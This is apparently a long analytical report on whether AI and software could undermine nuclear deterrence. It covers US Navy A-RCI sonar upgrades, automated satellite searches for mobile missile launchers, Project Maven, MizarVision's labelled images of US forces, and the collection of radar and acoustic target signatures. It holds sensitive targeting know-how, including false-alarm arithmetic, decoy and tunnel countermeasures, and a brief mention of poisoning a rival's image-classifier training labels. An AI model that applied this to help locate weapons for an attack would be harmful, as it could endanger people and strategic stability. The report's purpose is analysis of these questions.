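The upgrades mostly applied new processing to old sensors. The trade-press article *What is the U.S. Navy Acoustics-Rapid COTS Insertion (A-RCI) program?*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes upgrades made without altering the existing towed, hull and spherical arrays. But the first phase also added a towed array, the TB-29, according to *Acoustic Rapid COTS Insertion AN/BQQ-10(V) Sonar System*. That fiscal 2003 report came from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work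 in realistic conditions. Some of the early improvement therefore came from new hydrophones. A towed array trails behind a submerged submarine, so the addition would have been hard to see by satellite.

The new sonar software also needed new computers, because each generation demands more processing power, according to the Naval Submarine League, an American submarine association. A-RCI therefore changed both hardware and software, although the submarine looked the same from outside.

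### Testing the sevenfold claim

The figure that people quote most often about A-RCI is a sevenfold improvement. The programme's own documents attach the number to different things.

| Figure | What it describes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Up to" 7 times | Distance at which a towed array can track a target | Early test reports, as Lee Buchanan, then an assistant secretary of the Navy, described them |
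| 7 times | Performance of towed arrays "delivered to the Fleet" | Johnson's summary of his 2004 article |
| 7 times | Usable processing capacity, from the 1997 hardware to the 2002 hardware | Johnson's slides |
| 60 times | Fall in the cost of a unit of processing capacity over the same period | Johnson's slides |

Buchanan said only that early reports suggested "up to" a sevenfold gain, but the article's summary omits that qualification. The summary also pairs its sevenfold gain with the 60-fold fall in cost, just as the slides pair the two processing figures, so it may mistakenly present a gain in computing power as a gain in range. Increasing computing power sevenfold does not increase range sevenfold.

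By the earlier range formula, multiplying the range by seven requires a gain of k·log₁₀(7) decibels. That is about 17 dB with spherical spreading, 13 dB with practical spreading and 8.5 dB with cylindrical spreading. Johnson's slides include a chart of the gains that the programme had demonstrated over the older sonars. Its scale stops at 14 dB, so a gain of 17 dB wouldn't fit and 13 dB would be close to the top. The charted gains include the contribution of the TB-29 array, so processing accounts for only part of them.

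The claim could still be true of a particular test, because the ocean focuses sound into distant rings. In a hypothetical case, if a sonar could detect a submarine out to 8 kilometres and a few more decibels let it detect one in a ring at 56 kilometres, its maximum range would rise sevenfold. It would still detect nothing over most of the distance between, so the area it could search would grow far less than 49-fold.

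Johnson's slides give more useful evidence by comparing operators using recorded sound. The operators detected 23% of targets with the older sonar, 49% with the 1998 build, and 87% with the 2000 build. False alarms per run fell from 1.0 to 0.58, so they weren't just reporting more faint marks. They also made their first detections 27 minutes earlier on average.

The gain in range implied by these percentages depends partly on whether the signal fades. For a steady signal, a textbook energy detector that gives one false alarm in a thousand looks needs only about 2.5 dB to go from 23% to 87%. If the signal fades at random and the detector gets a single look, it needs about 11 dB. With practical spreading, the range would increase by a factor of about 1.5 to 5.5. The recordings support this substantial gain from processing better than they support a factor of seven.

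Another slide reports that specialists in acoustic intelligence recognised 76% of contacts, while 174 ordinary operators recognised 25%. If the two groups used similar displays, this suggests that training accounts for the threefold difference, and training is at least as hard for a rival to observe as software.

The 60-fold figure refers to the fall in the price of computing, which was happening everywhere. The savings on the sonars themselves were smaller. Johnson's slides put the budget for submarine acoustics at $7.6 billion for 1983–1993 and $3.6 billion for 1996–2006. Counting only contract costs, the fall was about sixfold. A foreign analyst who judged American effort by sonar budgets would have seen spending halve while the sonars were improving quickly.

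The same upgrades went to the Ohio class, which carries American nuclear missiles. Better hearing helps a missile submarine's crew notice a hunter and move away. So a rival that learned of A-RCI couldn't tell from the equipment whether it was meant to protect American missile submarines or to find the rival's own.

### The testers' record

For more than a decade, DOT&E objected that the Navy sent new builds to sea before anyone had properly tested them. Submarines deployed with the second phase of A-RCI without operational testing. In April 2001 the Navy's own test organisation stopped testing until the programme could certify that the system was ready. The third phase then needed six attempts to complete a ten-day test. In its report for fiscal 2003, DOT&E initially judged that the third phase missed some of its requirements but improved on the sonars it replaced.

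It was unclear whether each later build was better than the one before. In its fiscal 2007 report, DOT&E said that 12 submarines already had the 2004 build and six had the 2005 build, but that there was too little data to conclude that A-RCI had improved between builds. Some new features appeared "untapped" because equipment failed or crews lacked training. DOT&E reached the same conclusion in its fiscal 2008 report. Five years later, it found that performance in the areas it had tested was unchanged from earlier versions.

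DOT&E's report for fiscal 2015 matters most for nuclear deterrence. It judged the 2011 build's passive sonar effective against older classes of submarine in some environments, but not in all environments or against modern threats. This was almost 18 years after the first A-RCI submarine and followed a long series of builds. DOT&E rated the 2013 build effective against "moderately quiet" nuclear and diesel submarines and found that it outperformed the 2011 build.

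The 2011 build scored better than earlier builds on measures of operator performance, even though its overall rating stayed the same. A sonar can improve each year and still fail against modern submarines if they are also getting quieter, or if the remaining gap is too large for processing to close.

The Navy also had trouble arranging a fair test. A damaged TB-29 array prevented testers from assessing some features of the 2011 build. The Navy cancelled a test event for the 2015 build because the diesel submarine that was to serve as a demanding target became unavailable. For the 2011 build, the official measure of success against submarines was the time between the system's detection of a target and the operator's. This shows how quickly a crew notices what the computer has already found, but not whether the computer could find the target from farther away. DOT&E asked the Navy to choose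 a measure closer to the mission.

Laboratory tests avoid some of these problems. For the 2015 build, the Navy played recordings of foreign submarines to 20 fleet operators on both the new software and the 2013 version, so it could compare the two on identical sound. Unlike sea trials, such a test leaves out submarines that no one has ever heard, because a recording exists only if a sensor was close enough to pick up the submarine. Software that scores well on the recordings may do no better against the quietest missile submarines, which a disarming attack would have to find.

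### Builds since 2019

The latest detailed public assessment, DOT&E's *Acoustic Rapid Commercial-off-the-Shelf Insertion (A-RCI)* for fiscal 2022, covers builds 17 and 19, which the Navy began installing in August 2019 and November 2020. It reports that the testers had too little data for even a preliminary judgement. The Navy had completed part of a laboratory test but no sea trial, partly because submarines were busy with other work.

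Less information is public after that. Neither DOT&E's *FY 2023 Annual Report* nor its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has an article on A-RCI. DOT&E's *Oversight List* for September 2024 doesn't name the programme either, though its entry for the Columbia class, the next American missile submarine, may cover the sonar. DOT&E had dropped A-RCI once before, in July 2014, for lack of resources, and restored it three months later because it was worried about the sonar's performance.

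The programme continues. In an undated notice, the U.S. Navy seeks a contractor to build and install hardware and software for technology insertion TI-28 and its successor on five classes of submarine. The Navy is also changing the sensors. It began fitting a new hull-mounted Large Vertical Array to Ohio-class submarines in 2021 and plans to add it to about half of two production blocks of Virginia-class boats. In its *AN/BQS-25 Lightweight Low Cost Conformal Array (LwLCCA)* notice, it also looked for suppliers of a passive array for the rear of the sail, the tower on top of the hull, but that array is for situational awareness and avoiding collisions. Any gain in current American sonar is therefore likely to come from both new hydrophones and new code, which makes the share due to software even harder to isolate than it was in 1999.

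Published work on sonar processing, including machine learning, can't fill the gap. Its best documented gains, such as the 4 dB from the 2024 track-before-detect filter, are small compared with those claimed for A-RCI. A navy with thousands of hours of classified recordings could train better models than any university. But those recordings come from encounters in which its existing sonars succeeded, so the navy would still have to send submarines to sea against a quiet opponent to learn whether the models detect anything those sonars miss.

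## Can AI find mobile missile launchers in images already being collected?

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 90 Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and the Gulf states, mostly at night, from trucks that hid between launches. The United States and its allies controlled the air and diverted many aircraft to the search. Aircrews reported destroying around 80 launchers, but a survey of the air war later commissioned by the US Air Force could not confirm that any had been destroyed. It concluded that most of the targets, and possibly all, were decoys, tanker lorries or other vehicles that looked like launchers from the air.

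Aircrews often knew roughly where to look, because a missile launch is visible from far away. Patrolling aircrews saw a launch on 42 occasions, but located the launcher precisely enough to release a weapon on only eight of them. Iraqi crews had shortened the Soviet drill for firing a Scud and could drive off within minutes.

Better software might have distinguished some launchers from tankers and shortened the time between a picture and a decision, but it could not have shown a launcher parked under a bridge.

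### From image to candidate list

Automated image search software cuts a satellite picture into small overlapping squares. A neural network scores each square by how closely it resembles the examples of the target it was trained on. The software drops squares that score below a threshold, merges neighbouring hits into single candidates and ranks them. A person then checks the list and may request a closer look at the best candidates from another satellite, a drone or an aircraft, a step intelligence analysts call cueing.

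*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), by Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri, measured how much time a neural network can save in searching images. They trained the network on fewer than 100 Chinese air-defence sites and ran it over commercial images of 88,640 square kilometres of south-eastern China, an area about the size of Austria. The network scored about 19.6 million squares, and merging the hits left about 2,100 candidates covering 0.15% of the land. Four people with no experience of image analysis then checked the candidates in 42 minutes on average. A conventional search by eye took 81 times as long, or about 57 hours.

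Both searches scored about 90% on F1, a measure that combines the share of real sites found with the share of reported sites that were real. The software saved a great deal of time but did not make the search noticeably more accurate.

Three years later the same group improved its search of the same stretch of coast without needing a new satellite. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) reported in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* that a newer network cut the candidate list from about 2,100 to 354 and still found all 16 known sites. They then trained separate detectors for launch pads, missiles, single launchers and groups of launchers. Combining these detectors' scores around each candidate cut the remaining errors by more than 85%, again without losing a site.

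### Why a site is easier to find than a launcher

The Missouri researchers were mainly looking for launch sites rather than launchers. A typical Chinese air-defence site has four to six launch pads in a ring, linked by short roads, and this layout remains in place for years. The launchers move between sites, leave for exercises or sit in sheds. Marcum and colleagues therefore defined a site by its pads, and warned that a single image often can't distinguish an active site from a disused one. Their system could find every site in a province without showing whether any of them held a missile that day.

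Old images are good enough for finding launch pads, but an image of a mobile launcher can be out of date within minutes. Archived images can still show which garrisons, roads and shelters launchers tend to use, and so where to look next.

Fixed nuclear sites are easy to find for the same reason. In 2021, open-source researchers found 320 new missile silos in China, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation. One lead was a short video on Chinese state media, which pointed Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists to a missile training area of about 1,000 square kilometres. Inflatable domes covered the silos under construction there, but the domes were easy to see. The searchers had months to look for silos that could not be moved.

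Cannaday and colleagues trained a detector for launchers. On balanced test sets it recognised 99.7% of launchers and correctly rejected 99.4% of the other squares. When the tests included empty launch pads and missiles as lookalikes, the detection rate fell to 97.5%. The researchers ran it only on a square 640 metres wide around each of the 354 candidates, about 145 of the province's roughly 90,000 square kilometres.

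### The arithmetic of false alarms

A detector that does well on a balanced test can produce mostly false alarms when its target is rare. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers among 10 million objects of similar size, mostly lorries, and a detector finds 99% of the launchers but mistakes 0.1% of the other objects for launchers. It would flag 99 launchers and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so each alert would have about a 1% chance of being real.

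The Missouri launcher detector wrongly accepted about 0.6% of the other squares, which at the same scale would mean about 60,000 false alarms. That comparison is a little unfair, because many of its test squares came from around missile sites and were harder to classify than open countryside. Even so, Cannaday and colleagues calculated that a detector with 99% accuracy would make 88,000 errors over 10,000 square kilometres. They warned that analysts who face lists this long suffer "error fatigue" and lose faith in the software.

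A second sensor changes the picture, provided that it makes different mistakes. The table applies several variations to the illustrative country.

| Search | Launchers found | False alarms | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two equally good, independent sensors that must agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |
| The same first sensor, and an independent second that finds 50% and wrongly accepts 1% | 50 | 100 | 33% |
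| Two good sensors, but 1,000 lookalikes fool both | 98 | 1,010 | 9% |
| One sensor, with the search narrowed to 500,000 objects | 99 | 500 | 17% |

The second row is the best case for the attacker. A large arsenal could attack all 108 places on a list, but a list of 10,000 is more than six times the number of deployed warheads that New START allowed each side. In the fourth row, one in ten of the first sensor's false alarms also triggers a false alarm in the second, which removes most of the benefit.

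In the last row, the analyst uses knowledge of where launchers are likely to be instead of a second sensor. Ruling out 95% of the vehicles, perhaps because they are far from any missile base or on roads too weak for a heavy launcher, removes 95% of the false alarms. But that knowledge can be wrong, and if a crew breaks its habits and drives somewhere the analyst has ruled out, the analyst will miss the launcher.

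Checking the alerts also takes time. The Missouri novices checked about 50 candidates a minute. At that pace, one person would need over three hours to check 10,000 alerts. Ten people would need 20 minutes, in which a launcher moving at 40 km/h would cover 13 kilometres. Checking for launchers would probably be slower, since a ring of concrete pads is easier to recognise than one lorry among thousands.

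If the second sensor has already photographed the same places at nearly the same time, comparing the two sets of images takes only software. Otherwise, satellites or drones have to check 10,000 points within minutes, and the number available sets the limit. Better detection software still helps by reducing the number of points to check. With one sensor alone, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 0.1% to 0.001% for half the alerts to be real.

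The owner would also need to verify the detector's apparent accuracy. To be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of launchers, the owner needs about 300 independent test cases without a miss, three times the number of launchers in the example. Repeated pictures of the same vehicle in the same garrison aren't independent.

Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued in 2019 that problems like these keep AI from threatening nuclear deterrence, because there are few pictures of nuclear launchers and many of lorries. *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (Kallenborn, 2019), a reply in the online defence journal *War on the Rocks*, objected that a detector never works alone, since people can verify its results, other sensors can follow up, and spies can narrow the search. Kallenborn also thought that an attacker needs to know enough only at one moment, so the system doesn't have to work every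 day.

Kallenborn's first point is right, and the second and last rows of the table show why, though he conceded that checking takes time beyond what the software needs. His second point is harder to accept, because an attacker has to recognise such a moment when it comes. Without knowing how many launchers the detector misses, the attacker can't tell whether all of them are in view.

### Project Maven

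US forces have used automated detection in war since December 2017. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, trained algorithms on large amounts of drone video and satellite imagery to recognise people and vehicles. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after staff protests, and the software company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts feeds from drones, radar and satellites on one screen with text reports. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, took over much of Maven's image recognition in 2023.

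One early case shows how a detector can work as designed and still contribute to a mistake. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. According to *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), most surveillance was trained on the compound, and Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, who survived, says the three men inside were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The other two died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim.

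The algorithm found a real vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the failure came at the next step of the kill chain, when people misidentified it. A search for launchers faces the same difficulty, and the attacker would have to identify a hundred vehicles at once.

Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. The investigation's headline goes further, linking the introduction of AI to increased harm. The timing alone can't establish that Maven was the cause, because the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier that year. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified, so public records can't settle the matter.

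Maven's part in the Barisha attack became public only in 2026, almost seven years later, in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. According to Shabibi, the United States had fielded many such systems years before outsiders knew about them. The programme itself had been public knowledge all along, and Google employees had openly protested against it, but outsiders did not know where the software was running or what it had found.

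### MizarVision and the American build-up

In February 2026, the Chinese company MizarVision began posting satellite pictures of American forces gathering for a war with Iran, labelled in Mandarin with aircraft types, missile-defence batteries and locations. On 27 February, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, the company reported seven F-22 fighters parked at Israel's Ovda air base and four more on the runway. The United States and Israel attacked Iran about 24 hours later. MizarVision also tracked the aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford from Crete. To look for a second carrier, the Abraham Lincoln, it combined images with flight-tracking data and followed a patrol aircraft to the sea area where the ship was probably operating.

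MizarVision has fewer than 200 employees, according to NDTV's *China's Eyes In Space Exposed US War Machine Before 1st Bomb Fell*, and owns no satellites. It uses software to label images that others take, so its work gives a rare public view of what a software upgrade can do with existing sensors. But almost everything it labelled was parked on a known airfield, set up at a known base or sailing on open water, so it was much easier to find than a launcher hidden among lorries.

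Nobody has settled whose satellites took the pictures. The company doesn't disclose its sources. The main accounts are:

- **Chinese satellites.** The Finnish site Verkkouutiset, in Verkkouutiset's *Kiinalaiset satelliittikuvat näyttävät USA:n asevoimien ryhmitystä lähes reaaliajassa*, reported that MizarVision uses data from six private Chinese operators and the European Space Agency. The largest operator is Chang Guang, whose Jilin-1 constellation has more than 120 satellites.
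- **Western satellites.** A Chinese research group, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, compared the pictures with satellites' known orbits and concluded that most came from American and European companies. The newsletter China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* also describes the images as sold from Western satellites.
- **A denial.** Vantor, a large American imagery company, told FlightGlobal that it sells nothing to Chinese entities, including MizarVision.

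The European Space Agency's free optical images have pixels 10 metres wide, so an F-22 would cover about two of them. The sharp pictures must have come from somewhere else. A mixture of Chinese and Western sources would fit these accounts best, and Vantor's denial doesn't rule out a purchase through a reseller. A rival that counted only Chinese satellites could misjudge what such a company can see.

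Whether Iran used MizarVision's work is also disputed. In March, NDTV found no confirmed evidence that it had, though Iran later struck several of the sites pictured, including al-Udeid air base in Qatar. On 5 April, ABC News reported that American defence intelligence officials believed Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the data to plan strikes, according to IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops*. When Washington imposed sanctions in May, the U.S. State Department accused MizarVision only of publishing images of US military activity (*Fact Sheet*, 2026). It accused a second company, The Earth Eye, of providing images to Iran, and Chang Guang of collecting images to meet Iranian requests.

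The most specific allegation concerns a 17 July strike that killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had obtained sharp images of the base from Chinese sources beforehand, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*. The officials didn't name the companies, and Beijing denied that Chinese firms supply such material. A White House official said no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* reports a Saudi analyst's claim that the images may have been Russian.

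American officials have fairly consistently said that Iran received foreign pictures. There is much less evidence that MizarVision's automatic labels mattered, and it comes mainly from the ABC News report. Iran had known where the bases were for years. Fresh pictures could show which aircraft were there that week, but a trained analyst could have identified them from the same images without AI, only more slowly.

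### What survived in Iran

The same war tested the search in the other direction. American and Israeli forces hunted Iran's mobile launchers from 28 February until a ceasefire on 7 April, with aircraft overhead and thousands of strikes. Israel estimated that Iran had started with about 470 launchers, and said in March that it had destroyed or disabled around 60% of them. Digitpatrox's summary of a CNN report gives the breakdown as about 200 destroyed and another 80 disabled because strikes had blocked their tunnels.

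In early April, US intelligence estimated that about half of the launchers were still intact, while Israeli officials said only about 25% were operational, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*. The figures differ largely because the American one included buried launchers and the Israeli one did not. In Israel's own March count, 270 of the 470 launchers, or 57%, had not been destroyed, which is close to the American estimate.

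A month after the ceasefire, the American estimate had risen. A US official said Iran had kept about 75% of its prewar mobile launchers and 70% of its missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump’s Hormuz blockade for months* (2026). Iran had reopened almost all its underground storage sites. The same week, President Trump said Iran had "probably 18, 19 percent" of its missiles left. Kyiv Post's *US Intel Says Iran Retains Most Missile Sites* cites a New York Times figure of about 70% for launchers, but that figure may come from the same intelligence as the official's.

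If Iran did start with 470 launchers, a loss of 25% to 30% means it lost about 120 to 140, well below the 200 that Israel had counted as destroyed. Iran may have repaired some, or the two governments may have started from different totals. Some of the 200 may also have been damaged vehicles or decoys, as in 1991. The figures are still uncertain. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* reports that in November officials put Iran's remaining missiles at 1,500 to 2,500, and that Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of the Iranian military, described such estimates as "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information".

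None of these assessments separates the launchers that software found from those that pilots, drone crews or spies found, so we can't tell from the war how well AI performed. Using all these methods, two of the best-equipped air forces in the world left at least half the launchers intact after more than five weeks with control of much of the sky. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have only minutes or hours, but its nuclear warheads would destroy launchers over a much wider area than conventional bombs, so it wouldn't need to locate them as exactly.

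### How defenders reply

Iran made its launchers hard to track by firing from them and then driving them away, according to two people familiar with the American intelligence cited by KQ2, a local American news outlet. They compared the problem to the one the US had faced against the Houthis in Yemen. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* reported that Iran had also dispersed its launchers across the country before the war and kept shifting them between sites. During the ceasefire, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Iran's leaders that "we know what military assets you are moving and where". If that was true, vehicles were easier to watch during the ceasefire than to catch during the fighting.

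Tunnel entrances don't move, so satellites can find them easily. American and Israeli aircraft struck Iran's tunnel entrances and then the bulldozers sent to clear them, which kept dozens of launchers out of action while the bombing lasted. Once it stopped, Iran dug out most of its stores. For a nuclear power, the value of a tunnel depends on whether the threat of retaliation from a launcher that emerges days or weeks later is enough to deter an attack.

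Decoys work by creating false alarms. If a state with 100 launchers fields 900 decoys that look identical to the attacker's sensors, an attacker who detects all 1,000 still has only a one in ten chance of aiming at a real launcher each time. A better detector doesn't help, because the recordings contain no difference to detect. The attacker needs another kind of evidence, such as heat, radio traffic or the support vehicles that travel with a real launcher. The Missouri method of combining launchers, missiles and pads is a simple version of this. The defender can give its decoys escorts too, though this costs more. The Iraqi experience suggests that even a modest number of decoys can be enough when the searchers are in a hurry.

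Kallenborn proposed that a defender could target the software itself, either by secretly changing the labels on a rival's training images so that a network learns to treat launchers as something harmless, or by feeding the network manipulated pictures. The defender would need access to the rival's data and could not easily check whether the deception had worked. Kallenborn presented this as an option to explore and gave no example of a state having done it, whereas decoys and tunnels have a much longer record of use.

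Governments can also restrict access to satellite images. In April 2026, the Trump administration asked American companies to withhold images of the Middle East, and Planet Labs restricted access to everything it had taken since 9 March, according to IBTimes UK. This leaves anyone who relies on those companies with fewer images to search, however good their software is, but it does not restrict images from Chinese satellites.

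Pimpale expects most of these countermeasures to fail eventually. He accepts that a state can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but thinks an attacker with a large lead in AI would counter them faster than the defender could devise new ones. The Iranian record doesn't test his argument, because Iran faced aircraft rather than the dense satellite constellations he assumes, and its opponents had not built a system to find every launcher at once.

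## Does collecting target signatures give early warning?

A signature is the pattern of radar, sound, heat or visible light by which software or an analyst recognises a type of target. Software has to learn signatures from examples, and collecting these examples can bring a ship, aircraft or submarine close to the target. A rival that cannot see new code might therefore notice the collection, perhaps years before the code is useful.

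### What the software has to have seen

A radar image of a vehicle consists mostly of bright points, where flat plates or corners send the pulse back towards the antenna. Each plate or corner does this in only a few directions, so when the vehicle turns a few degrees, some points vanish and others appear.

The angle is only one source of variation. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), which the French defence ministry helped to fund, lists the radar's frequency and noise, movable turrets and doors, removable fuel tanks, and nearby objects. The ground matters too, because pulses bounce between it and the vehicle. One image every half degree around a vehicle, from three heights, makes 2,160 images. Repeating this for thirty versions of the ground makes 64,800, without counting different turret positions.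 The French team concluded that measuring every combination is infeasible.

Snow, leaves and mud change the background with the seasons. In the French simulations, wet soil made little difference to recognition, but ground roughness changed accuracy by about four percentage points. At sea, seasonal changes in water temperature bend sound along different paths, so a summer recording may be a poor guide to how a target sounds in winter.

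If its training examples don't cover the conditions in which it will be used, the software can fail badly while still scoring well on its owner's tests. Two public collections of radar images, one American and one Chinese, show how large the failure can be.

### Radar images of vehicles

In the mid-1990s, two American military research bodies, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force Research Laboratory, built MSTAR, a collection of radar images. An airborne radar imaged ten types of military vehicle, most of them Soviet designs such as the T-72 tank, from all directions on open grass. The public set has 14,557 images. In the standard test, a neural network is trained on images taken looking down at 17 degrees and then identifies vehicles in images taken at 15 degrees, which modern networks do with about 99% accuracy.

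Much of that score does not come from recognising vehicles. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes a version in which a single serial-numbered vehicle represents each type, so the test shows the same machine as the training images, from almost the same angle. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the middle of every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still named the missing vehicle 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because it had learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle.

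*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that a team at China's National University of Defense Technology built to be a harder replacement for MSTAR. It contains radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to lorries, in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The paper reports 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, which leaves about 97,000. Eight people spent six months collecting the data, and 16 more spent about four months labelling and checking it. A drone carried the radar 120 to 400 metres up, which put it within about 600 metres of the vehicles at the angles used.

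Liu and colleagues tested ten networks. The table gives the best score on each test, where guessing would score 2.5%.

| What changed between training and test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from a random split of the images | 96.4% |
| The radar's frequency band | 89.2% |
| The radar's polarisation (the orientation of its waves) | 84.6% |
| The viewing angle, from 15 degrees to steeper ones | 43.1% |
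| The setting, from open ground to city, factory or woodland | 33.6% |
| The direction the vehicle faced | 29.0% |

A different network performed best in each of the last three rows, and an owner who had no examples from the new conditions wouldn't know which to choose. The collection also provides little evidence about weather, because the team flew mostly at night and only when it was dry.

Shaya repeated the change of setting with another network, whose accuracy fell from 97% on familiar ground to 23% on new ground. Hiding everything except the vehicle raised accuracy on new ground to 31%, so the background had caused some of the errors. In a separate test with a fixed amount of training data, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Older work on MSTAR found higher accuracy. A survey, *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic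 Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), gives averages of 98% for images taken at 30 degrees and 76% at 45, but that test uses only a few types of vehicle.

A library that is good for some vehicles and poor for others causes a worse problem than one that is poor for all of them. Shaya trained a network on images of 30 vehicle types from the test angle and of ten others only from 45 degrees away. It recognised those ten 9% of the time, compared with 22% when the training data had no images of any type from the test angle. It mislabelled 90% of their images as one of the other 30 types. An attacker with good images of a rival's lorries and poor ones of its new launcher could end up with software that confidently identifies the launcher as a lorry.

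A larger network doesn't obviously help. Shaya tried one pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, and it relied on the background more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. This was one model with one training recipe, so another might do better. *ONCship* (2026), a study of ship noise, similarly argues that a bigger network can't make up for too narrow a range of recorded conditions. If so, a state with better algorithms would still have to collect examples from a wide range of conditions.

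### Recording submarines

Public work on underwater recognition relies on merchant ships, because they broadcast their identity by radio. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026), in *UniqueShip*, matched those broadcasts to recordings from hydrophones off Canada's Pacific coast to collect the noise of 4,218 vessels. They found that earlier studies had used the same ships in both training and test data. On one widely used dataset, accuracy fell from 89% to 42% when no ship appeared in both.

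A navy hunting missile submarines may want to know how well software recognises a vessel it has recorded before, even though a test that measures this is flawed for a scientist who wants to tell tankers from tugs. *QiandaoEar22* (2024) reports up to 99.56% accuracy at picking out individual ships recorded for the purpose. So a recording of the particular boat seems to be much more useful than recordings of other boats. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships raised accuracy by about 2.5 points, while doubling the hours of sound raised it by about one.

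A submerged submarine broadcasts nothing, so a navy has to record it near a known base or follow it to sea. The US Navy has an archive of such recordings, since it played recordings of foreign submarines to sonar operators when it tested its 2015 software. The crew being recorded may never know if a submarine is doing it, but a surface ship is much easier to spot.

On 8 March 2009, USNS Impeccable, a US Navy ocean surveillance ship built to tow a long line of hydrophones, was in the South China Sea about 75 miles south of Hainan island. China had begun operating nuclear-powered attack and missile submarines from a new base on Hainan, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *US-Chinese Anti-Submarine Cat and Mouse Game in South China Sea*. Five Chinese vessels surrounded the ship. Two stopped directly ahead of it and forced an emergency halt, and their crews dropped pieces of wood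 in its path, according to the Pentagon statement in Fox News' *Raw Data*. A US Navy photograph shows a man on a Chinese trawler with a grapple hook, apparently trying to snag the hydrophone line. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate it was the most serious incident since 2001, when an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided.

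Accounts of what the ship was doing differ. The Pentagon's spokesman called it "routine operations", according to Garamone's official report, *Chinese Vessels Shadow, Harass Unarmed U.S. Survey Ship* (2009). EBSCO's *USNS Impeccable Incident, March 2009* reports the American version, that the ship was on a "surveillance mission" and towing anti-submarine equipment. AMTI, a maritime project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says the ship was believed to be surveying the waters around the submarine base. The Federation of American Scientists said the Navy was collecting data on both the submarines and the seafloor, to find the boats in peacetime and hunt them in war. These accounts are compatible, because a sonar operator needs to know both what the target sounds like and how sound travels in the area.

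Chinese leaders most likely believed that the Impeccable was gathering sound to help track their submarines, according to UNCLOS Debate's *Overview of the US-China impeccable incident*. They could see the ship and knew it was towing something, but they couldn't tell what the hydrophones had picked up, whether the recordings were any good, or what software would use them.

### How good a warning is it?

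The case for watching the collection of target signatures has three parts. Collectors need access to the target, which its owner may be able to observe. They have to collect repeatedly, because signatures vary with angle, speed, equipment and season. And the signatures have few civilian uses, since hardly anyone outside military and intelligence services needs to know the sound of a particular missile submarine.

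Collecting signatures is a weak warning sign because states do it all the time. Navies record each other's submarines to protect their own ships and to judge how quiet a rival's boats have become. The United States built a small class of ships for this work long before modern machine learning, and after the incident it said that its operations would continue. The new submarine base easily explains the Impeccable's presence off Hainan. The ship would have been just as likely to be there if Washington had no new algorithm in mind, so its presence was almost no evidence that one existed. A change from the usual pattern, such as a sudden run of voyages when the rival has launched no new boat, would be stronger evidence.

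Old archives weaken the warning further, because a state could train new software on recordings from the 1990s without collecting more. Thirty years after the Americans imaged those vehicles, the French defence ministry was funding research that used the images as its test, and Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of published studies in the field still rely on them. Old recordings are enough only while the target stays the same. If a rival builds a new class of submarine or fits quieter machinery to an old one, the state has to start recording again. Collection is therefore probably a better sign of new weapons than of new software.

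Commercial images can replace some spying on land. The Missouri researchers, for example, trained their detector for air-defence sites on these images alone. Vehicles are harder to identify. Liu and colleagues say that most satellite radar datasets open to researchers have resolutions coarser than a metre and too few viewing angles to classify vehicles well in cluttered places, though governments can take or buy sharper images. *Cross-modal learning for SAR target recognition using optical vision foundation models* (2026) used ordinary photographs to improve radar recognition, but scores stayed low and the vehicles were all civilian. No commercial service is publicly known to sell recordings of missile submarines on patrol.

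### Can simulation replace the measurements?

The strongest objection is that an attacker could calculate the signatures instead of collecting them. A program can take a 3D model of a vehicle, simulate how radar pulses would bounce off it, and produce as many labelled images as the user wants.

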